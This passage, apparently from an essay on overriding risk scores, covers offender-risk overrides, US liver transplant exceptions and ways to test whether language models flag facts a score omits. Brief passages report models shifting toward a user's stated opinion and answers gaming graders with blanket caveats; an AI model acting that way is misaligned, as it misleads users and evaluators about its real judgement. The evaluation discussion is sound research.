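Orton and colleagues mention that an assessor might reasonably want an override when the tool omits a risk factor that drives a person's offending, or when a high-risk person is physically incapacitated. Incapacity closely resembles the broken leg example, but it calls for an override to a lower risk level, and only about 370 of the 40,539 people received one. Assessors seem to have used overrides mostly out of caution. They also used them at different rates depending on gender, race and type of offence, which could reflect prejudice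 or real differences in risk.

The figures for overridden offenders alone need care, because the AUC can fall even when the overrides are sound. Suppose that people at a tool's low, medium and high levels normally reoffend at rates of 5%, 15% and 30%. Assessors find 100 people with a serious risk factor that the tool omits. The tool rates 50 of them low, of whom 10 will reoffend, and 50 medium, of whom 20 will. Since 30% of the group will reoffend, "high" is the right level for them on average. But moving them all to "high" lowers the AUC within the group from 0.62 to 0.5, because everyone now has the same level. The Ontario comparison is less open to this objection, since the adjusted levels also cover people whose results nobody changed.

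An override may also serve an aim that the AUC doesn't measure. An assessor might raise the risk level of a man with an average chance of reoffending because any new offence would probably be very serious. That could be a reasonable decision, but it isn't a better estimate of his chance of reoffending. Recording it as "high risk" hides the reason. The woman's doctor could make the same mistake by adding points to her bleeding score to keep her in hospital for her son's sake. It would be more honest to leave the score at 1 and record separately why she should stay.

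The decision can also change the outcome. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians did badly at predicting violence on a psychiatric ward. If the staff took precautions with patients whom the clinicians considered dangerous, some accurate warnings would have looked like false alarms. The same could happen when an assessor raises a person's risk level and that person is then supervised more closely.

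Dawes and colleagues accept that such explanations are possible for individual studies. They object that somebody would have to invent a new one for each field in which formulas have outperformed human judgment, and that no data support these explanations. This is a good reply for the literature as a whole, but a weaker one for the Ontario overrides. Nearly all of those raised the level, which would normally bring closer supervision, so one explanation could cover most of them.

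### Exceptions to the US liver score

The US system for allocating livers has a procedure for departing from its formula, whereas in the cases so far one person decides. Its Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score uses laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list. Patients under 12 have a separate version, called PELD. The laboratory results can miss some dangers, such as a small liver cancer that hasn't yet affected how the liver works. A hospital that thinks a patient's score is too low can ask for an exception, which replaces the score with a higher one.

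UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) lists nine diagnoses with standard criteria:

- hepatocellular carcinoma, the commonest liver cancer
- hilar cholangiocarcinoma, a bile-duct cancer
- hepatopulmonary syndrome and portopulmonary hypertension, which affect the lungs
- hepatic artery thrombosis
- cystic fibrosis
- familial amyloid polyneuropathy
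- primary hyperoxaluria
- metabolic disease

A patient who meets the criteria gets the exception automatically. Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, which began work in May 2019. The board has three specialist panels, for children, for adults with tumours and for adults with other conditions (McDermott, 2025, *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance*).

The reviewers have guidance from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2020), which runs the system. This guidance replaced the separate agreements that each region used to have, and it covers conditions that don't justify an exception. For example, ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, is common in these patients, but according to the guidance, there is too little evidence to grant an exception for its typical symptoms.

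For other conditions, the guidance specifies the evidence a hospital must send. McDermott's proposed update on fluid around the lungs, for instance, would require records of at least one litre drained on four occasions in the past four to six weeks. The guidance also recommends a score for each condition, so neither the patient's doctor nor the reviewer has to make up a number. The score is usually three points below the median for patients who recently received transplants near the donor's hospital.

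Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, counts 10,126 first requests in the two years from late June 2022. Software approved about 30% of them. It also approved 84% of the renewals, which a hospital must request every 90 days. When first requests went to the review board, the results varied widely by panel:

| Panel | First requests | Approved |
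|---|---|---|
| Adult liver cancer | 4,431 | 82.7% |
| Children | 1,084 | 67.0% |
| Other adult conditions | 1,490 | 52.1% |

UPMC describes an analysis of 4,179 liver-cancer requests from July 2022 to July 2024 that didn't qualify for automatic approval. Reviewers approved 84% and refused 15%, and hospitals withdrew the other 1% after approval. The analysis leaves out requests that hospitals withdrew before a decision and those that went through because no reviewer responded within 21 days.

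An approval rate of 84% doesn't show that the decisions were right. Hospitals may send mostly well-founded requests, reviewers may be lenient, or the standard criteria may be too narrow. The figure also counts requests rather than patients, and some of the 3,124 patients had more than one request.

Refused requests concerned more aggressive cancers than approved ones, with average blood levels of a tumour marker almost three times as high (44.9 against 15.5 nanograms per millilitre). Scott Biggins, who worked on the analysis and chairs OPTN's liver committee, takes this as evidence that the human reviewers were judging the complex cases properly. The difference suggests that the decisions weren't arbitrary, but it also means that the reviewers weren't simply giving priority to the sickest patients. An aggressive cancer may return after a transplant, which is a reason to give a scarce liver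 to somebody else, so deaths on the waiting list only partly measure how good the reviewers' decisions were.

### Whether exceptions gave patients an advantage

Exceptions decided case by case did poorly by that partial test. Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality*, studied 60,322 adults who joined the list between June 2016 and April 2022, of whom 17% received such an exception. The exceptions raised recipients' average score from 11.9 to 23.9.

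Those patients did not die at a higher rate than other patients with the same laboratory score, as would be expected if they had been in hidden danger. Each extra point went with a death rate about 2% lower. The researchers also calculated a c-index, which works like an AUC but takes account of when patients die. It was 0.889 for the laboratory scores and 0.857 for the scores with exceptions, so the exceptions made the ranking slightly less accurate.

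The effect was larger in children. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* (2023) reports on 2,026 patients under 18, of whom 58.3% received an exception before leaving the list. The c-index was 0.843 without the exceptions and 0.763 with them. At the same final score, children who had reached it on laboratory results alone were almost nine times as likely to die before a transplant as those who had reached it through an exception. A transplant can hide how much danger a patient was in, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

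The pattern is similar for heart transplants. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* reports that, in the two most urgent categories, patients with exceptions died at lower rates than patients who met the standard criteria.

The picture changes when the comparison includes the standard exceptions as well. Schumacher gives these rates for June 2022 to June 2024, per 100 patient-years of waiting:

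| Patients | Died or became too sick | Received a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 17.9 | 131.5 |
| Liver-cancer exception | 17.8 | 97.4 |
| Other exception | 17.5 | 177.8 |

The transplant rates count only time when a patient was eligible for offers. Patients with exceptions for other conditions received livers fastest, but all three groups died or became too sick for a transplant at almost the same rate. If the system is meant to equalise that risk, it seems to do so on average.

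An average can hide large differences between diagnoses, though. Ishaque, Beckett and colleagues, in *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception and Non-exception Liver Transplant Candidates*, followed 23,686 adults from 2020 to 2022 and adjusted for differences between the groups. Compared with patients without an exception, liver-cancer patients had a 27% lower transplant rate but a similar risk of dying or dropping out. That risk was 1.7 times as high for patients with lung complications and about twice as high for those with bile-duct cancer. Both types of condition are among the nine standard diagnoses, so even an exception with written criteria can give patients too little priority.

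Whether exceptions gave patients an advantage depends on the type of exception and what their priority is compared with. Exceptions granted case by case often gave patients more priority than their risk of death justified. Liver-cancer patients had no clear advantage over patients without exceptions, and some patients with rarer conditions were still worse off.

The national board may have reduced the excess. After it began work, the share of adults with case-by-case exceptions fell from 21.5% to 12.8%, though this doesn't prove that the remaining exceptions are more accurate. Before the board began work, some regions had been more generous than others. In 4 of 11 regions, *Regional Variation in Appropriateness of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma Model for End-Stage Liver Disease* found no significant extra risk among patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer, compared with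 patients who had the same laboratory score.

None of these measures would suit an exception that has nothing to do with the risk of death. In the UK, hospitals can list some patients outside the Transplant Benefit Score, as *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* explains. These patients include people with itching that no treatment controls, who receive offers according to how long they have waited. Severe itching is morally relevant whether or not it shortens anyone's life, and a separate route lets it count without overstating these patients' risk of death.

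### Telling people what the model lacks

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people use a model's output better when they know what it leaves out. In their study, 664 people predicted house prices. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a model's estimate of the price. The researchers had built the model without three of the most informative facts: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Some participants were not told this. Others learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and a further group also saw a reminder beside every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, then priced 12 more without feedback.

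The reminders changed how people worked. Participants with a lot of experience of browsing homes tended to disregard the model, but with reminders they combined its estimate with the facts it lacked. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the quality of the materials. Neither change made the predictions significantly more accurate:

| Group | How much closer than the model, on average |
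|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| Prompt at the start only | $15,560 |
| Prompt at the start and reminders | $20,226 |

The single prompt made less experienced participants' predictions worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that people who knew the model had gaps, but had no reminder of what those gaps were, adjusted its estimates in unhelpful ways. That counts against general warnings, such as a login-screen notice that the software doesn't consider everything.

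People beat the model in all three groups, unlike in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, probably because the model lacked such useful facts. Adding them would have raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 80.6%. The set-up also left little room for a prompt to help, since all eight facts were on the screen and the practice round showed which ones mattered. About 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the facts the model lacked when they described their method. A doctor reading a long medical record can overlook much more and may never learn what happened to the patient, so a flag could help more in a hospital than it did here, though we can't tell from this experiment.

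In field studies that Holstein and colleagues summarise, staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline did not follow a risk model indiscriminately. They also used other information, which helped them avoid missing some children at risk. Other studies found that human discretion reduced disparities between groups in child welfare but could widen them in criminal justice.

### Turning repeated flags into variables

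The studies suggest that people should depart from a score rarely and for a stated reason, and that a reason that keeps recurring should no longer be left to individual judgement. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding the facts that clinicians consider important to the formula and testing them there. Even an overall impression of a patient can be a variable if somebody records it as a rating. Grove and Meehl suggest tape-recording case conferences to build a list of the facts that clinicians cite when they argue for a decision. An advisory model produces a similar list if it names the feature that led it to flag each case.

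What should happen to an item on the list depends on how often it comes up and why it matters. For the bleeding score, it might look like this:

| Flagged fact | What the hospital does about it |
|---|---|
| Takes a blood thinner | Adds a trial field to the form, and gives it a weight if outcomes support one |
| Only carer of someone who can't be left alone | Writes a standing exception: look for overnight care before deciding on discharge |
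| Leaves tomorrow for a month at sea | Lets the doctor decide, with a written reason |

Staff would need to fill in the trial field for every patient, not just those the model has flagged. Otherwise the data would cover only patients somebody was already worried about, and nobody could tell how similar patients fare without a blood thinner. A trial field can't determine how much the carer's duties should count, so the hospital has to decide what to do about them and put that decision in writing.

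The record of each case should include the original score, the flagged feature, the person's decision and the reason for it, all written down before anyone knows the outcome. Ahn and colleagues could check the liver exceptions only because the system stored both the laboratory score and the higher one. If assessors overwrote the score, nobody could tell whether the changes had helped. The reasons can show whether a doctor overrode the score because of a special fact or because they weighed the usual facts differently.

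Transplant systems turn individual exceptions into rules. *Characteristics of patients with epithelioid hemangioendothelioma (EHE)*, a German hospital's review of a rare tumour, mentions a patient who received a liver through an individually approved exception. In 2010 the tumour became a standard exception for patients who had been on the list for at least a year and had no disease outside the liver. In the US, McDermott reports that the median score approved for 13 conditions was three points below the local median at transplant. The liver committee proposed recommending that score for conditions that had no recommendation yet, and the full median for more severe ones.

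This makes decisions more consistent, but it can make old mistakes permanent. The score that reviewers usually approved may have been too high, as Ahn and colleagues' results suggest for case-by-case exceptions in general. If the Ontario assessors' overrides partly reflected prejudice, a tool that learned from them would apply that prejudice to everyone. Someone therefore has to check a proposed predictor against outcomes, and people affected by a proposed moral consideration should have a say in how it counts.

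A very high rate of exceptions is a warning sign. When 58% of children on a waiting list receive one, either the score suits children badly or exceptions are too easy to get, and granting more would fix neither problem. Exceptions should also expire, as those for liver patients do after 90 days. A note that the woman's son can't be left alone should expire too, because a relative may have moved in by her next visit.

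## Testing whether the model flags the right cases

Before a hospital acts on a model's flags, it needs to know how many out-of-schema cases the model catches and how often it flags a case without good reason. The first is hard to measure from records of real use, because nobody has a list of the cases the model missed. A builder can avoid this problem by writing test cases and deciding the right response to each one beforehand.

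### Three versions of the same case

The matched triples proposed for training can also test the model, provided it has never seen them. For the woman who vomited blood, the first version might again say she takes no medicines, the second that she takes warfarin, and the third that she uses drops for dry eyes. The model answers each version in a separate conversation, and the prompt gives no hint that anything is missing.

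The builder then scores four things separately:

- *Noticing*: the answer to the warfarin version contains a warning that the answer to the first version lacks.
- *Naming*: the warning identifies warfarin and explains why it matters.
- *Changing*: the advice differs from the advice in the first version, in a way that doctors agreed on before the test.
- *Silence*: the answer to the eye-drops version contains no warning.

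| Answer with warfarin | Answer with eye drops | Notices | Names | Changes | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | Discharge | No | No | No | Yes |
| Discharge, but other factors may apply | The same, as in the first version | No | No | No | No |
| Warfarin raises her risk; discharge | Discharge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Admit, as something here looks unusual | Discharge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
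| Warfarin isn't in the score; check the last dose before deciding | Discharge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As above | Check the eye drops before deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A single score would hide the differences between these models, which need different fixes. The third contains the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, while the last needs more training on cases with irrelevant facts.

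The score for changing advice needs a correction, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, reports that two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers. Rewording the questions had a larger effect. Consistency ranged from 67% to 93% across ten models, although that check used only 15 questions. The third version provides a baseline for this noise. If adding warfarin changes the advice in 70% of triples and adding eye drops changes it in 15%, only the difference of 55 points is good evidence that the model responds to relevant facts.

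Evaluators should measure the catch rate separately for kinds of fact held back from training. A model might catch 90% of cases about kinds it was trained on, such as medicines and dependants, but only 45% of cases about held-back kinds, such as distance from a hospital or refusal of transfusion. The lower figure better predicts how it will handle a fact that nobody anticipated. Ten triples on each of 20 kinds are more informative than 100 on each of two, since a model that overlooks distance in one case will probably overlook it in most others.

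Even the lower figure may be too optimistic, since somebody still had to think of the kinds of cases held back. The reasons doctors give for overriding the score are a useful source of test cases because nobody invented them with the model in mind.

### What existing tests cover

In medicine, the closest existing test uses pairs of cases instead of triples. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the *Einstellung effect*, the habit of applying a familiar solution after the problem has changed. They started from a large dataset of patients covering 49 diseases and kept cases in which the true diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable. For each case, they wrote a second version that keeps most of the description but replaces the evidence that separates the two diseases, so the rival becomes the right answer. This produced 5,383 pairs. Four physicians checked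 1,500 of them and found 96.1% sound.

The main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeated its diagnosis on the altered version. If a model got 800 originals right and repeated the diagnosis for 240 of their altered versions, its rate would be 30%. It would also help to count only the triples in which the model got the first version right, because the builder learns little from a changed answer to the second version if the first answer was wrong.

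Chen and colleagues report severe trap rates even for frontier models that did well on the original cases. GPT-5 ignored the key evidence entirely in more than 35% of the errors they analysed for it. When it did mention the evidence, it more often analysed it too little than explained it away. GPT-5 was also one of three models that vetted the pairs, so it had presumably accepted many of the altered diagnoses it later missed. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can recognise a difference when it compares two cases directly but overlook it when answering one alone.

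However, the altered facts in these pairs are symptoms, which any diagnostic model is supposed to weigh. A model could do well on them without ever considering who is waiting at home. The pairs also include no irrelevant changes, so they can't test whether a model stays silent when it has nothing to flag. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) concerns a related weakness in how models revise their judgement as evidence about a patient changes.

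Tests of moral reasoning usually make it too easy for models to notice what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence. Almost all present cases in which the writer has already highlighted the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. By their count, one paper gives models a raw stream of information to search. Another 23 test whether models can identify or weigh the relevant facts, some only indirectly, and three test whether models can tell that they need more information.

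A builder can avoid this by taking the first version of each triple from real notes and adding the decisive fact where a nurse might have put it. "Lives with son, needs someone with him" in the middle of a line about her address is a harder test than a closing paragraph about her duties as a carer. Several models did worse than the public on Kilov and colleagues' stories once the writers had added irrelevant details, which suggests that the difference could be large.

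*MoReBench* (2025), the source of the philosophers' checklists mentioned earlier, scores reasoning against 23,018 criteria that 53 experts wrote for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a point that a perfect answer must include to −3 for something that would badly damage it. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. The others concern clear reasoning, how the considerations fit together, and whether the advice is helpful and harmless. Half of the dilemmas are meant to stay private, which reduces the risk that models will have trained on them.

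Even so, a total score can hide the failure that matters here. If a checklist has 22 criteria worth two points each and one worth three for mentioning the woman's son, an answer that leaves him out loses only 3 of 47 points, or about 6%. Averages by type of criterion are more revealing. According to MINT Lab, models averaged 41.5% on the criteria for logical reasoning and 77.5% on those for avoiding harm. An answer can do well on the harm criteria just by being cautious.

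Tennant, Henke and colleagues came closer to a triple test in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They took 200 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas and simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In some conversations the user added small talk about the weather, and in others a new fact that counted against the model's first answer. For example, when a model advised a hotel guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, the guest might reply that they had no wifi and were leaving in two hours.

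A judge model rated each answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Adding talk about the weather did not change the ratings on average, while adding relevant facts moved them by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas. The ratings of Claude's answers moved less, and by only 0.15 when a new fact favoured the action in dilemmas about AI agents. These results are encouraging, but the weather is an easy distractor, more like the woman's dark red coat than her eye drops.

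The models did worse with other changes that should have made no difference. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the two arguments in separate messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the researchers used only one random seed per model. But when the arguments came in separate messages, all four models gave significantly more weight to the later one. Three models also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by 2% to 6.5% on average.

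A fair set of triples should therefore put the decisive fact early in some cases, late in others, and sometimes in a second message. It should also include cases in which the doctor has already said they plan to send the patient home, because a flag is most useful then and the model may be least likely to raise one.

### How many flags are right

Triples make flags look more reliable than they will be in use. In 100 triples, a model that catches 80% of out-of-schema cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would produce 80 correct flags and 20 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. Decisive omissions are much rarer in real cases. If 50 of 1,000 patients are out-of-schema cases, the same model would produce 40 correct flags and 95 false ones.

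| | False-flag rate of 10% | False-flag rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-schema cases flagged | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Other cases flagged | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Total flags | 135 | 59 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 68% |
| Review time, at five minutes a flag | 11.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Review time per real case found | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |

In general, if a share π of cases are out of schema, the model catches a share s of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

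share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false-flag rate than on the catch rate. Catching all 50 cases at a false-flag rate of 10% would raise that share only from 30% to 34%.

A model could easily be worth using even if 70% of its flags are wrong. On the earlier illustrative costs, if each flag cost 0.2, the same as a question, and each correct flag saved 37, the same as finding a patient on blood thinners, then 135 flags, 40 of them correct, would cost 27 and save 1,480. A flag that names one fact is also quick to dismiss.

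That calculation assumes that doctors keep reading the flags. If they came to expect false alarms and skipped half the flags at random, they would find only 20 of the 50 patients. With a model that caught only 60% of the patients but had a false-flag rate of 2%, they would find 30, provided that having fewer false alarms kept them reading every flag. The builder therefore has to measure how doctors respond to the flags after a few weeks of use, as well as how the model performs on the first day.

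Doctors may also put too much trust in the absence of a flag. The first model leaves 865 patients unflagged, and 10 of them are out-of-schema cases. That is a risk of 1.2%, down from 5%, but a doctor who assumes every unflagged patient is clear will miss all 10.

The false-flag rate in this calculation should come from ordinary patients, because the irrelevant facts in triples are chosen to provoke false flags. Establishing a low rate takes many patients. Even 150 in-schema cases with no false flags would be compatible with a true rate of 2%. To estimate π, the builder also needs people to review a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones, for decisive facts outside the schema.

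### Why guessing rates measure something else

Published figures on how often models guess may look like a shortcut. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual recall from a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate thus covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so out of every 100 questions it answered about 5 wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 37.

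These questions test for gaps in the model's factual knowledge. In the woman's case, the model may know everything it needs about warfarin, bleeding and carers and still give advice based on nine values. If someone asks what a score of 1 implies, "discharge" is a correct answer, so a factual benchmark would mark it right. The rate also doesn't rise when the model names a missing consideration, and there is no equivalent of the eye-drops version. A model that readily says it doesn't know something might also be quicker to flag an omitted feature, but a builder would have to run the triples to find out.

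### How a good result can mislead

With thousands of answers to mark, most builders will use another language model as the judge, and its errors can outnumber the model's false flags when those are rare. Suppose the judge detects every real flag but also wrongly detects one in 5% of answers that contain none. A model with a true false-flag rate of 2% would then appear to have a rate of about 7%, and the apparent share of correct flags would fall from 68% to 38%. Errors of this size are plausible, since the judge that Tennant and colleagues used gave exactly the same rating as people 86% of the time, compared with 94% agreement between two people. A sensible precaution is to have people check every false flag the judge reports and a sample of the answers in which it finds no flag.

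Judges can also reward hedging. *MoReBench* warns that longer answers tend to meet more criteria because they contain more material. One of its two scores corrects for this by multiplying the result by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters, so a model that scores 60 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 30. This correction would work poorly for flags because it would also penalise useful explanations. It is better to ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the answer presents warfarin as a reason to change the plan, and require it to quote the sentence that does so. The builder can test the judge by including a few vague, cautious answers that deserve no marks.

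Blanket caveats are a problem even when humans grade the answers. AbstentionBench accepts a partial answer with caveats, which suits its purpose, but in a test of flags that rule could give full marks to a model that ends every answer with "other factors may apply". The triples reveal this habit because the model also adds the sentence to its answers to the first and third versions, where it counts as a false flag.

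Disagreement about which facts are relevant is harder to deal with. Doctors will mostly agree that warfarin is relevant, but some may think the woman's son is a matter for social workers and irrelevant to advice about bleeding. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers compared models' judgements with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. If only the builder labels the facts, the test will measure how often the model agrees with the builder.

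As with the training cases, carers should therefore help label the facts, and everyone should do so before seeing any of the model's answers. For each fact, they should say separately whether it deserves a mention and how much it should count, because people who disagree about how much a fact counts may still agree on whether to mention it. The builder should report results separately for facts on which the labelers are evenly split, and can at least check there that the model treats similar families alike. *MoReBench* offers some evidence that scoring can stay neutral about the conclusion. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas, and the two sets earned almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

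A low overall false-flag rate can also hide that one group receives most of the false flags. Suppose 95 of the 950 in-schema patients speak through an interpreter and account for 10 of the 19 false flags. Their rate is 10.5%, compared with 1.1% for everyone else, but the overall rate is 2%. These patients would face more questions and longer waits, and doctors might learn to dismiss flags about them, including correct ones.

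Ninety-five patients are too few to measure such a rate precisely, so the builder should write extra third versions in which the only change is, for example, that the patient uses an interpreter or a wheelchair. If the advice shouldn't change, the model shouldn't flag the case. But the correct label depends on the case. Needing an interpreter doesn't affect whether an ulcer bleeds again, but it matters if the plan is to send the woman home with a printed list of warning signs in a language she can't read.
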